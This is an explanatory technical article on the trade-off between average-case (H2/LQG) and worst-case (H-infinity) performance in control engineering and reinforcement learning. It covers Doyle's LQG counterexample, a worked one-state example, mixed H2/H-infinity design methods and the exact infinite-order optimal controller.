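# Trading average performance for worst-case guarantees in control and reinforcement learning

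## What are nominal and worst-case performance, and why can one controller rarely have the best of both?

Control engineers design controllers, which steer physical systems automatically. Examples include an autopilot that holds an aircraft level and a program that keeps a chemical reactor at its working temperature. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to do this kind of job by trial and error. Both fields can judge the result by its nominal performance or its worst-case performance. Nominal performance is how well the controller or learned program does under the conditions its designer planned for, with ordinary random noise and nobody trying to make it fail. Worst-case performance is how well it does under the most harmful disturbance, or the most harmful error in the designer's model, within a stated limit.

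A controller with the best possible performance under ordinary conditions usually does badly under some particular disturbance, and a controller that withstands that disturbance usually performs somewhat worse under ordinary conditions. For linear systems, engineers can calculate this tradeoff exactly, and since the 1980s they have had methods for choosing a balance, chiefly mixed H2/H-infinity design. The tradeoff is less consistent for learned controllers, since training them against an adversary sometimes lowers their ordinary performance and sometimes raises it.

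### Feedback and the average-cost controller

A feedback controller works in a loop: it reads measurements, computes an input, applies it and reads again. Engineers describe the system inside the loop (the "plant", in their jargon) by its state, a list of numbers such as position and speed that holds everything about the past that matters for the future. In the simplest useful model the state changes by a linear rule:

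$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the input the controller applies. The disturbance $w_t$ is anything that moves the state but is not set by the controller, such as wind, friction, or a change of load. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the plant.

The designer defines good control by a quadratic cost at every step, $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$. The first term penalizes distance from the target, which sits at zero, and the second penalizes effort; $Q$ and $R$ set the relative weights. Because of the squares, one large deviation is penalized more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, which is important in the example further down.

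Suppose the controller can measure the whole state, and suppose the disturbances are white noise, meaning random pushes that are independent from one step to the next. The controller with the lowest long-run average cost is then the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u_t = -K x_t$, and the designer finds $K$ by solving what is known as a Riccati equation for a matrix $P$:

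$$P = Q + A^\top P\,(A - BK), \qquad K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

Substituting the formula for $K$ into the first equation leaves $P$ as the only unknown. $x^\top P x$ is the total cost from state $x$ onward if no further disturbance arrives. The equation requires this total to equal the current step's cost plus the total from the next state, with $u$ chosen to minimize that sum.

Real sensors rarely measure the whole state, and their readings are noisy. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore adds a Kalman filter, an algorithm that continually updates its best estimate of the state by comparing an internal model's predictions with the sensor readings. The controller then applies the LQR gain to this estimate as if it were the true state. If the plant matches the model and the noise is of the assumed kind, no other controller has a lower average cost.

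### Doyle's counterexample

That optimality depends on an accurate model, and models always contain some error. Stability margins measure how much error a loop can tolerate before it goes unstable, meaning that deviations grow instead of dying out. The gain margin is the factor by which the real actuator's strength can differ from the model's before this happens. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. By the 1970s, theorists had proved that a continuous-time LQR loop stays stable even if the actuator loses up to half its strength, or lags by up to 60 degrees. They did not yet know whether LQG had any such guarantee.

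Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled it with a counterexample. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none."

The plant in the counterexample has two states and is unstable if left alone. It has one sensor, on the first state, and one actuator, on the second, and the same random disturbance hits both. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, and the disturbance has intensity $\sigma$. The optimal control gain and the optimal filter gain come out as multiples of two simple numbers,

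$$g = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Let the real actuator be $m$ times as strong as the filter's internal model assumes. From the equation that governs stability, Doyle found that the loop can be stable only if $m < 1 + 1/(gd)$, with a similar limit from below. In the best case, as $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink towards zero, $g$ and $d$ both approach 4, and an actuator just 6.25 percent too strong is enough to destabilise the loop. As $q$ or $\sigma$ grows, the tolerance falls towards zero. Engineers had often treated exactly those two changes, a lower penalty on control effort and a larger assumed disturbance, as rules of thumb for making a design less sensitive. Doyle added that plants which are stable on their own can show the same vanishing margins, so the problem is not limited to unstable plants.

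*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reworks the example in discrete time, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The optimal loop is too fragile to use in practice. It goes unstable if the actuator's gain rises by 0.07 percent or falls by 2 percent, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees.

The problem also occurs in real plants. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) applies LQG to an alignment loop of LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. Several of the LQG designs beat the existing hand-tuned controller on both of the engineers' figures of merit, but all of these had poor phase margins, which got worse as the design put more weight on the detector's range. The hand-tuned controller was mediocre on average cost, but it was the one that met the stability requirements for use in the instrument.

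The LQR guarantee is a continuous-time result, but much of what follows is in discrete time. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a discrete-time problem in which the controller measures the full state, yet the upper gain margin shrinks towards zero as one parameter of the problem does. So the Kalman filter is not the only source of small margins. Average cost under a fixed model includes no penalty for being close to instability, so minimising it need not produce a controller with a safe margin.

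Loop transfer recovery, an early repair, trades average performance for better margins. The engineer designs the Kalman filter as if the sensors were less noisy than they are, scaling the assumed sensor noise by a factor $\rho$. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the loop's sensitivity to error approaches that of LQR for a large class of plants, and its margins become good. Meanwhile, as Ravanbod, Noll and Apkarian point out in *An extension of the linear quadratic Gaussian-loop transfer recovery procedure*, the average cost under the true noise grows without bound. The engineer can stop wherever the margins look acceptable, but must accept the resulting average cost. The more direct answer was to include the worst case in the mathematical formulation from the start.

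### An average and a peak over frequencies

Any disturbance signal is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, from slow drifts to rapid alternation. A stable linear loop responds to a sine wave with another of the same frequency, scaled by some factor. The matrix $T(\omega)$ contains these factors at frequency $\omega$, from the disturbance to the weighted state and input that make up the cost. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe the two ways of reducing $T$ to one number that have dominated the field. One integrates the squared response over frequency, and the other takes the maximum response over frequency.

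In the discrete-time form that Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, use, the squares of the two norms are

$$\|T\|_{2}^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \operatorname{trace}\big(T(\omega)^* T(\omega)\big)\,d\omega, \qquad \|T\|_{\infty}^2 = \max_{\omega}\ \sigma_{\max}\big(T(\omega)^* T(\omega)\big).$$

The left-hand expression is the square of the H2 norm. The trace adds up the squared response over all directions a disturbance can take, and the integral averages over frequencies. White noise has equal power at every frequency and in every direction, so this average equals the long-run average cost under white noise of unit strength. LQR and LQG controllers minimise this cost.

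The right-hand one is the square of the H-infinity norm. Here $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value, picks out the worst direction, and the maximum picks out the worst frequency. It has a meaning in time as well as in frequency. Call the sum of a signal's squares its energy. Then the squared H-infinity norm is the largest ratio, over all disturbances of finite energy, of the total cost to the energy of the disturbance, an identity that Liu and Seiler (2023), in *Robust Regret Optimal Control*, state together with the design problem it leads to. The engineer fixes an attenuation level $\gamma$ and looks for a controller with

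$$\sum_t \big(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\big) < \gamma^2 \sum_t \|w_t\|^2 \quad \text{for every nonzero } w.$$

A smaller $\gamma$ is a stronger guarantee, so if a controller passes at one value of $\gamma$, the engineer lowers $\gamma$ and tries again, halving the interval each time, until no controller passes.

A limit on disturbances also helps with Doyle's problem of a wrong model, because the model error can be treated as an extra loop that takes the state and input and feeds a distorted version of them back in as a disturbance. As Kwakernaak explained in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (1993), the small gain theorem guarantees stability if the gain of the original closed loop times the gain of the model error is below one. A closed loop with H-infinity norm $\gamma$ therefore remains stable for every stable error of gain less than $1/\gamma$, but some error at that limit makes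 it unstable. George Zames started this line of work in 1979, the year after Doyle's note, by minimising the peak of a loop's sensitivity.

Kwakernaak also describes worst-case design as a game in which the designer picks the controller and nature, the adversary, then picks the disturbance that most degrades its performance. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets up the nominal and worst-case problems so that they differ only in the source of the disturbance. With random noise and no adversary, the long-run cost is the nominal cost, which LQG minimises. With no noise and an adversary whose average power may not exceed a fixed budget, the same cost is the worst-case cost, which an H-infinity controller minimises. The adversary is causal, meaning that its disturbance can depend on everything that has happened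 so far, including random noise, but not on the future.

Noise spreads its power evenly across frequencies, so a high response at a few of them is acceptable if the response elsewhere is low. An adversary puts all its energy at the frequency where the response is highest. Sabag and colleagues plotted the response across frequencies for a randomly generated plant with six states and two inputs. The H2 controller had the smallest area under its curve of any controller that does not use future disturbances, but also the highest peak. The H-infinity controller had a low peak and a large area. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) finds the same contrast when the controller observes only part of the state.

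### The same problem in reinforcement learning

The basic model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted a little. LQR is a Markov decision process in which the state and action are lists of real numbers and the reward is the negative of the quadratic cost.

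Here, an adversary is anything that interferes, within a stated limit, to lower the agent's reward. It may push a simulated robot sideways, alter the agent's actions before they reach the motors, or corrupt what the agent observes. The nominal reward is what the agent receives with no adversary, and the attacked reward is what it receives while a particular adversary interferes. Adversarial training exposes the agent, while it learns, to disturbances chosen to make it fail.

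Reinforcement learning differs from the linear theory in two ways. In the linear-quadratic problem, Lee and colleagues can write down the worst disturbance as a formula. In reinforcement learning, researchers have to search for it, often by training a second agent. The search may miss the real worst case, so the reward measured under attack can overstate worst-case performance. The second difference is that LQR is the true optimum for average cost, so any other controller can at best match it under nominal conditions. A trained agent is seldom the true optimum for any objective, so a robust agent could outperform it in both nominal and worst-case conditions.

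### One state, one number to choose

The smallest example that shows the whole conflict has a single state:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost } x_t^2 + u_t^2.$$

The system behaves like a boat that stays wherever the last wave left it unless someone rows. The controller $u_t = -f x_t$, with $0 < f \le 1$, takes back a fraction $f$ of the offset $x_t$ at each step. The closed loop is then $x_{t+1} = (1-f)x_t + w_t$. The cost of each step is $(1+f^2)x_t^2$, so for a given $f$ it depends only on how large $x_t$ gets.

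Start with white noise of variance one. In the long run the variance $v$ of the state settles down, and since each new push is independent of the current offset, the variances add: $v = (1-f)^2 v + 1$. Solving, $v = 1/(1-(1-f)^2) = 1/(f(2-f))$. The average cost, which is the squared H2 norm, is therefore

$$J(f) = \frac{1+f^2}{f(2-f)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f^2 + f - 1 = 0$, so the best gain is $f = (\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$, with an average cost of 1.618. The Riccati equation gives the same values. With every constant equal to one, it reduces to $P^2 = P + 1$, so $P = 1.618$ and $K = P/(1+P) = 0.618$.

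For the peak, send in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The squared gain from disturbance to state is

$$\frac{1}{|e^{i\omega} - (1-f)|^2} = \frac{1}{1 - 2(1-f)\cos\omega + (1-f)^2}.$$

For $f$ in this range the denominator is smallest at $\omega = 0$, a constant push, where it equals $f^2$. Multiplying by $1+f^2$ to get from the state to the cost gives the squared H-infinity norm:

$$S(f) = \frac{1+f^2}{f^2} = 1 + \frac{1}{f^2}.$$

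A constant push makes this easy to check by hand. If $w_t = 1$ forever, the state comes to rest only when the input exactly cancels the push, so $u = -1$ and $x = 1/f$. The cost per step is then $1 + 1/f^2$. The 1 is the squared input, which is the same for any controller of this kind, and $1/f^2$ comes from how far the state drifts before the input matches the push. Raising $f$ to 1 brings $S$ down to 2. Beyond that, the worst disturbance is one that flips sign at every step, and $S$ rises again. The Riccati condition that Lee and colleagues give for the existence of a worst-case controller yields the same limit for this plant, a squared gain of 2 with $f = 1$, so adding memory to the controller would not lower it.

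| Gain $f$ | Average cost | Squared peak gain | Average, against LQR | Peak, against LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (LQR) | 1.618 | 3.618 | – | – |
| 0.707 | 1.641 | 3.00 | +1.4% | −17% |
| 0.8 | 1.708 | 2.56 | +5.6% | −29% |
| 1 (H-infinity optimum) | 2 | 2 | +24% | −45% |

A gain below 0.618 or above 1 makes both nominal and worst-case performance worse. Between those values, improving one worsens the other. Designs with this property form a Pareto front, which for controllers of this simple form is the range from 0.618 to 1. As Barratt and Boyd noted in *Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design* (1989), analytic methods give the exact form of such trade-offs in only a few very special cases, and engineers compute the curve numerically in the rest.

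The table shows how lopsided the prices are. The move from 0.618 to 0.707 buys a 17 percent cut in the peak for 1.4 percent on the average. The last move, from 0.8 to 1, cuts the peak by another 22 percent of what remained and adds 17 percent to the average. Dividing one derivative by the other gives the going rate, the rise in average cost per unit of squared peak gain removed:

$$\frac{dJ}{-dS} = \frac{f\,(f^2+f-1)}{(2-f)^2}.$$

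The rate is zero at the LQR gain, about 0.09 at 0.707, about 0.24 at 0.8, and exactly 1 at the H-infinity optimum. It starts at zero because any smooth cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a small step away from the average-optimal design barely raises the average cost, while the peak usually starts falling straight away. The random six-state plant of Sabag and colleagues fits the pattern. They built a compromise controller that minimises regret, meaning the largest gap between its cost and that of an ideal controller which knows all future disturbances. Its average cost was 9.34 against the H2 optimum of 8.85, under 6 percent more, and its peak was much lower. Full worst-case optimality is therefore a strange default, because the last reduction in the peak raises the average cost at the highest rate on the curve.

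Setting $f = 1$ gives worse average performance than LQR but a flatter response. Under LQR, the squared gain of the example runs from 3.62 for a constant push down to 0.72 for a push that alternates in sign at every step. At $f = 1$ it is 2 at every frequency, because the closed loop is simply $x_{t+1} = w_t$, so each push lasts one step before the controller cancels it completely. The average and the peak are then the same number, and an adversary gains nothing by choosing one frequency over another. However, the squared gain for the alternating push is nearly three times what it was under LQR. Kwakernaak calls this flatness the equalizing property and describes it for mixed sensitivity problems, a family of H-infinity problems in which the optimal controller makes the weighted response constant over frequency. The intuition is that if the response peaked at one frequency, the designer could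 lower the peak by letting the response rise a little at the others.

In the example, reducing the response to slow disturbances must increase the response to fast ones, because the logarithm of the gain from disturbance to state averages to exactly zero over all frequencies for any value of $f$ between 0 and 1. Hendrik Bode had found a conservation law of this kind for feedback amplifiers by the 1940s.

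That law alone would make a flat response best for noise too, because among curves with the same average logarithm, the flat one has the lowest ordinary average. LQR's response isn't flat because LQR also penalizes effort. The penalty is the square of the effort, so correcting a push in several smaller steps incurs a smaller total penalty than correcting it all at once. LQR therefore removes 62 percent of the offset, then 62 percent of what remains, and so on. The remainders from random pushes partly cancel, but when all the pushes are in the same direction, the remainders add up, which produces the 3.62.

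A worst-case guarantee also depends on which errors are considered possible. By the small gain theorem, the loop at $f=1$, the H-infinity optimum, stays stable under any stable error that feeds the state and input back into the disturbance with gain below 0.71, compared with 0.53 for LQR. But LQR tolerates more if the only possible error is an actuator stronger than the model predicts. The loop then stays stable as long as the actual strength is below $2/f$ times the modelled strength, which is 3.24 times for LQR and 2 times for the H-infinity optimum. Liu and Seiler warn for a related reason against treating model error as just another disturbance: model error can make a stable linear loop unstable, which a bounded disturbance cannot do.

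### When the two goals do not conflict

Average and worst-case performance conflict only under some specifications. Suppose the boat's squared peak gain must be at most 4. LQR already achieves 3.618, so the designer can use it and give up nothing. No controller can achieve 1.9, however much average performance the designer gives up. Only bounds from 2 up to 3.618 require a sacrifice in average performance. Ravanbod and colleagues use the same reasoning to choose a design's robustness level. They take the LQG controller's level as the upper end of the useful range, because any looser bound leaves the LQG controller as the answer.

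Sometimes the same controller is optimal for both average and worst-case performance, so there is no trade-off. This happens in the boat example if we remove the penalty on effort, leaving a cost of $x_t^2$ alone. The average becomes $1/(f(2-f))$ and the squared peak becomes $1/f^2$. Both are minimised at $f = 1$, where they equal 1. Without the effort penalty, there is no reason to spread the correction over several strokes, and the best controller for random waves is also best for a steady current.

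## How does mixed H2/H-infinity design set the balance?

Mixed H2/H-infinity design states the trade-off as a single optimisation problem. The engineer fixes an attenuation level $\gamma$ and looks for the controller with the lowest average cost among all those that meet it:

$$\min_K \ \|T_K\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|T_K\|_\infty \le \gamma$$

Here $T_K$ is the closed loop with controller $K$. Lowering $\gamma$ from the LQR controller's peak to the smallest achievable peak moves the solution along the Pareto front from the average-optimal design to the worst-case one.

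For the boat with a constant gain $f$, mixed design chooses the smallest gain between 0.618 and 1 that meets the bound, such as 0.707 at $\gamma^2 = 3$. Real plants are harder because the gain is a matrix and the controller may also keep a memory of past measurements. In *LQG Cost Bounds in Discrete-Time H2/H∞ Control*, Mustafa and Bernstein (1990) wrote that the exact problem was, as far as they knew, still unsolved, and they instead minimised an upper bound on the average cost. Many of the methods below also minimise an upper bound, which changes the resulting controller.

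### One channel or two

Engineers often want to apply the H2 and H-infinity norms to different signals. For an aircraft, average performance might mean how far gusts push it off its altitude, while the main robustness concern is a wing that bends more than the model predicts. *Mixed H2/H∞ Control via Nonsmooth Optimization* (Apkarian, Noll and Rondepierre, 2008) sets up the general case, in which the H2 norm applies to one channel (a path from a disturbance to an output), the H-infinity norm applies to another, and a single controller affects both. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with one disturbance and two cost functions, with weights $Q_2, R_2$ for the average and $Q_\infty, R_\infty$ for the bound.

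What the H∞ bound guarantees depends on whether the design has one channel or two. With one channel, it limits the worst-case value of the same cost whose average the engineer minimises, as in the boat example. With two channels, it usually ensures that the system stays stable despite model errors in the second channel, by the small gain theorem, but it doesn't directly limit how high the performance cost can get. In *Mixed H2/H∞ control*, Khargonekar and Rotea (1991) interpret the two-channel problem as finding the best nominal performance subject to robust stability.

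Apkarian and colleagues note that an engineer could also minimise the H-infinity norm under a limit on the H2 norm, or minimise a weighted sum of the two. Doyle, Zhou and colleagues (1994), in *Mixed H2 and H∞ Performance Objectives II*, instead changed the disturbances, so that white noise and a signal of bounded power act on the plant at the same time. The controller then minimises a mixed norm of the result.

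### Replacing the average cost with an upper bound

*LQG control with an H∞ performance bound* (Bernstein and Haddad, 1989) introduced the most influential substitute for the exact problem. It is easiest to follow in the notation used so far, with one channel and a controller $u_t = -Kx_t$ that measures the whole state. The closed-loop matrix is $A_K = A - BK$, and the cost weights with the controller in place are $Q_K = Q + K^\top R K$.

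For a fixed stabilising gain, the average cost comes from a Lyapunov equation, which is linear in its unknown matrix $S$:

$$S = A_K^\top S A_K + Q_K$$

As with the matrix in the LQR equation, $x^\top S x$ is the future cost from state $x$ if there are no further disturbances. Under white noise of unit strength, each new disturbance adds $\operatorname{trace}(S)$ to the expected future cost, so $\operatorname{trace}(S)$ is the long-run average cost.

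Now suppose an adversary chooses the disturbances, but has to pay $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy it uses. Let $x^\top P x$ be the total cost from state $x$ onward, minus the adversary's payments, when the adversary plays as well as possible. Working out its best push at each step gives a Riccati equation:

$$P = A_K^\top P A_K + A_K^\top P\,(\gamma^2 I - P)^{-1} P A_K + Q_K$$

The extra term in the middle is the adversary's profit from pushing.

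The engineer can also use this equation to check the H-infinity bound without searching over frequencies. If the squared peak gain exceeds $\gamma^2$, some disturbance adds more to the cost than its penalty subtracts. The adversary can then scale that disturbance up without limit, so no finite $P$ exists. By the bounded real lemma, the squared peak gain is below $\gamma^2$ if and only if the equation has a solution for which $\gamma^2 I - P$ is positive definite and the loop stays stable even under the adversary's best strategy.

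The solution also bounds the average cost from above. Subtracting the Lyapunov equation from the Riccati equation leaves

$$P - S = A_K^\top (P - S) A_K + M, \qquad M = A_K^\top P\,(\gamma^2 I - P)^{-1} P A_K \succeq 0$$

Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side into itself expresses $P - S$ as a sum of positive semidefinite terms $(A_K^\top)^k M A_K^k$, so $\operatorname{trace}(P) \ge \operatorname{trace}(S)$. The same result follows more directly from the game. The adversary can do nothing, which makes the objective $x^\top S x$, so its best play makes the objective at least that large.

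Bernstein and Haddad minimise this upper bound, the auxiliary cost, instead of the average cost. They work in continuous time with a controller that has noisy sensors, and they apply the replacement to the equation for the state's covariance, which measures how widely the state scatters, rather than to the equation for the future cost. In ordinary LQG design, the engineer solves one Riccati equation for the control gain and another, separately, for the Kalman filter. In Bernstein and Haddad's design, the engineer has to solve three Riccati equations together, because the bound links the control and estimation problems. In a companion paper, *Steady-state Kalman filtering* (Bernstein and Haddad, 1989), they make the same replacement to design estimators with a bound on their worst-case error.

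The covariance version extends to two channels. In that case, the Riccati equation uses the weights $Q_\infty, R_\infty$, so its solution $X$ certifies the bound. The auxiliary cost is $\operatorname{trace}\big((Q_2 + K^\top R_2 K)X\big)$. Pai and colleagues show that with one channel, the covariance and future-cost versions give the same number.

### The central controller and what it minimises

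With one channel and full state measurement, the auxiliary cost has a minimiser that the engineer can find from a single Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + A^\top P\,\big(I + BR^{-1}B^\top P - \gamma^{-2}P\big)^{-1}A, \qquad K = R^{-1}B^\top P\,\big(I + BR^{-1}B^\top P - \gamma^{-2}P\big)^{-1}A$$

This is the central controller. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the $\gamma^{-2}$ term disappears and the formula becomes the LQR formula. Tamer Başar derived the gain in 1989 only as one that satisfies the H-infinity bound. Mustafa and Bernstein later proved that it also minimises three upper bounds on the average cost, the smallest of which is $\operatorname{trace}(P)$.

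Another of the three is the entropy of the closed loop:

$$-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \ln\det\big(I - \gamma^{-2}\,T(\omega)^* T(\omega)\big)\,d\omega$$

Expanding the logarithm in the entropy gives the ordinary average cost, $\operatorname{trace}(T^*T)$ averaged over frequencies, as the leading term. The next term is the average of $\operatorname{trace}\big((T^*T)^2\big)/2\gamma^2$, and higher powers follow. These later terms penalize a tall peak even when it stays below $\gamma$. In continuous time with one channel, the entropy equals Bernstein and Haddad's auxiliary cost. Some papers define entropy with the opposite sign and call the same controller the maximum-entropy controller.

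The central controller at level $\gamma$ also minimises a risk-sensitive objective. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) gives this objective as the logarithm of the expected exponential of the total cost, which puts extra weight on very bad runs. For large $\gamma$, it is approximately the mean cost plus $1/(4\gamma^2)$ times the variance of the cost, each divided by the length of the run. In effect, an engineer who uses the central controller accepts a higher mean cost in exchange for lower variance, whether or not the H-infinity bound requires a higher mean.

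The boat shows what this does to the answer. For it, the Riccati equation reduces to

$$f(f+1) = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}, \qquad P = 1 + f$$

When $\gamma^2 = 4$, LQR already meets the bound, so it solves the original problem, with an average cost of 1.618. The central controller instead minimises the auxiliary cost, which is an upper bound on the average cost. It uses $f = 0.758$ and has an auxiliary cost of 1.758, against 1.921 for LQR, but its average cost is 1.673, which is 3.4 percent higher than LQR's. LQR's upper bound is far above its true average because its peak gain is close to the limit, where the cost added by the adversary's disturbances nearly equals the penalty on them. Minimising the upper bound therefore moves the design away from the limit, even though LQR already meets it.

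The central controller's extra cost brings its squared peak gain down to 2.74, well under the 4 that the engineer specified. An engineer who knows this can treat $\gamma$ as a tuning parameter and raise it until the actual peak reaches the intended value. On the boat, setting $\gamma^2 = 5.83$ gives a squared peak of 3. This recovers the best constant gain exactly, because the boat has only one number to adjust. In a larger plant, the central controllers form a one-parameter family among many possible gains, and that family may not include the best gain for a given peak.

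How much this matters depends on how tight the bound is. Mustafa and Bernstein proved that the gap between each upper bound and the true cost of a given loop shrinks in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$ as $\gamma$ grows. The gap is small in a three-state example from Pai and colleagues. The LQR controller has an H2 norm of 9.92 and an H-infinity norm of 9.26, so it already meets an H-infinity limit of 14, and imposing that limit should not raise the H2 norm. Minimising the auxiliary cost under the limit gives an H2 norm of 9.95 and an H-infinity norm of 8.50. The unnecessary increase in the H2 norm is 0.3 percent, which is negligible in practice.

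### Convex, game-theoretic and nonsmooth methods

With two channels, the single Riccati equation no longer solves the problem. Searching directly over gain matrices is also difficult, because the set of acceptable gains can be non-convex and standard convex optimisation then does not apply directly. Pai and colleagues give a two-state plant on which two gain matrices both meet an H-infinity limit of 3.5 but their average does not.

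Khargonekar and Rotea made the mixed design problem convex by changing variables. When the Riccati condition for the covariance version is written as an inequality, the gain $K$ appears only in products with the matrix $X$. Replacing $KX$ with a new unknown $Y$ and rearranging the quadratic terms into a larger matrix gives a condition linear in $X$ and $Y$. The auxiliary cost is convex in the same unknowns. The engineer can therefore solve for $X$ and $Y$ with an algorithm that cannot get stuck in a local minimum, then recover the gain as $K = YX^{-1}$.

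They also proved that constant gains come arbitrarily close to the best possible auxiliary cost, even when the alternatives include controllers that measure the disturbance as well as the state. Adding memory therefore does not help with the auxiliary cost, though it does help with the true average cost, as the next part explains. When the controller has only noisy sensors, a central H-infinity estimator reduces the problem to the one with full measurement, and the resulting controller needs no more internal variables than the plant model has.

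David Limebeer and co-authors framed the two objectives as a game between the controller and the disturbance. In pure H-infinity design, the controller minimises a cost and the disturbance maximises the same cost. In the mixed version, each player has its own cost. The disturbance is chosen to violate the attenuation bound, and the controller minimises a quadratic cost given that disturbance. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. Pai and colleagues note that coupled Riccati equations characterise this controller too.

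In the 1990s, linear matrix inequalities became the popular tool because they can express many specifications at once. Carsten Scherer developed them for mixed problems with sensors and several objectives. Apkarian and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The first is that methods that make the problem convex either lose a good deal of performance or produce controllers with many internal variables. The performance loss comes largely from using one matrix to certify both norms, as in the auxiliary cost. The second drawback is that the number of unknowns in the certifying matrices grows with the square of the number of plant states, and the solvers fail on large plants.

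Their own method drops those matrices and minimizes the true H2 norm subject to the true H-infinity bound, so the only unknowns are the controller's entries. For a plant with 50 states, two sensors and two actuators, a controller with three internal variables has 25 entries, whereas the matrix-inequality version would add about 2,500 unknowns. The engineer can also restrict the controller's structure, for example to keep it simple enough for existing hardware.

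The difficulty moves to the H-infinity norm, which is a maximum over frequencies and therefore has kinks. When two frequencies tie for the highest peak, a small change in the controller may lower one and raise the other, so the norm has no single slope there. At each step, the algorithm approximates the norm from below with a collection of flat surfaces and uses that approximation to take a cautious step. While the controller violates the bound, the algorithm mainly reduces the violation and allows a limited rise in average cost. Once the controller meets the bound, the algorithm lowers the average cost without violating the bound again. Apkarian and colleagues prove that the method converges from any starting point, but only to a point that satisfies the conditions for a local optimum. In the early phase, it may stall at a controller that still violates the bound.

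The same compromise appears in Pai and colleagues' tests of HIFOO, another nonsmooth package that works on the H2 norm directly. In the two-channel version of their three-state example, with the peak limited to 18, HIFOO reached an H2 norm of 4.65, which matches LQR to two decimals, and a peak of 17.9. The minimiser of the auxiliary cost had an H2 norm of 4.67 and a peak of 15.2, again well below the limit. But with the limit at 14, HIFOO returned a useless controller with an H2 norm above 10,000, and at 6 it found nothing feasible, while the convex method solved all three cases.

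### The exact optimum needs infinite memory

The order of a controller is the number of internal variables it updates as it runs. A constant gain has order zero, and an LQG controller has the same order as the plant model. Megretski (1994), in *On the order of optimal controllers in the mixed H-2/H-infinity control*, proved that the exact solution of the mixed problem has infinite order whenever the H-infinity constraint affects the solution, even though the pure H2 and H-infinity problems both have solutions of finite order. No computer can run a controller of infinite order exactly, which helps explain why engineers kept using substitutes and approximations.

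Malik, Kargin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control*, found an exact formula for the optimal controller in the frequency domain. They treat the bound as a separate limit at every frequency and attach a price $\Lambda(\omega) \ge 0$ to each. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\Lambda \succeq 0}\ \min_{K}\ \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \operatorname{trace}\Big(T_K^* T_K\,(I+\Lambda) - \gamma^2 \Lambda\Big)\,d\omega$$

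where $T_K$ and $\Lambda$ both depend on $\omega$. They prove strong duality, which means that the best prices give exactly the optimal value of the original problem with no gap.

For a fixed multiplier $\Lambda$, the inner minimisation is an H2 problem with a different noise. The term $I + \Lambda$ replaces white noise with noise that is stronger at frequencies where $\Lambda$ is positive. Classical filtering theory gives the solution, which is the H2 controller for white noise plus a correction, because past disturbances now help to predict future ones. At the optimum, $\Lambda$ is zero at every frequency where the response is below the limit. The optimal mixed controller therefore has the best average performance for a fictitious noise with extra power only at the frequencies where the response would otherwise exceed the limit.

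The boat's controller detects each push one step late, which slightly changes the formulas of Malik and colleagues and reduces the conditions to an equation in one unknown. For $\gamma^2 = 3$, the optimal squared response is exactly 3 for every disturbance with a period longer than about 12 steps. At all other frequencies, it is 6 percent higher than LQR's. The fictitious noise has 42 percent more power than white noise at zero frequency (a constant push), and this excess falls to zero at the 12-step period. The best constant gain, 0.707, meets the same limit but changes the response at every frequency, raising it by 24 percent for a push that alternates at every step.

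The next table compares the resulting average costs with those of the simpler designs.

| Limit on squared peak gain | Exact optimum | Best constant gain | Central controller at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 1.673 |
| 3 | 1.627 | 1.641 | 1.731 |
| 2.5 | 1.682 | 1.725 | 1.806 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At a limit of 3, the exact optimum's average cost is about 0.6 percent above LQR's, compared with 1.4 percent for the best constant gain and 7 percent for the central controller. All three coincide at the strictest possible limit, where only one response meets the limit.

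The flat stretch also explains why the controller has infinite order, at least for a plant with a single disturbance. The squared response of any finite-order loop is a ratio of two polynomials in $e^{i\omega}$, and if such a ratio is constant over a band of frequencies, it is constant everywhere. So no finite-order controller can produce a response that is flat over one band and falls away outside it, although a controller of high enough finite order can come very close.

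The controller has infinite order, but a short list of numbers determines it. Malik and colleagues show that, for a plant with one disturbance, the optimal noise spectrum depends on a single vector with as many entries as the plant has states. Their algorithm starts with a guess for this vector and computes the noise spectrum it implies. It then splits the spectrum into a filter and its mirror image in time (spectral factorisation) and uses the filter to compute a new vector. It repeats these steps until the spectrum stops changing.

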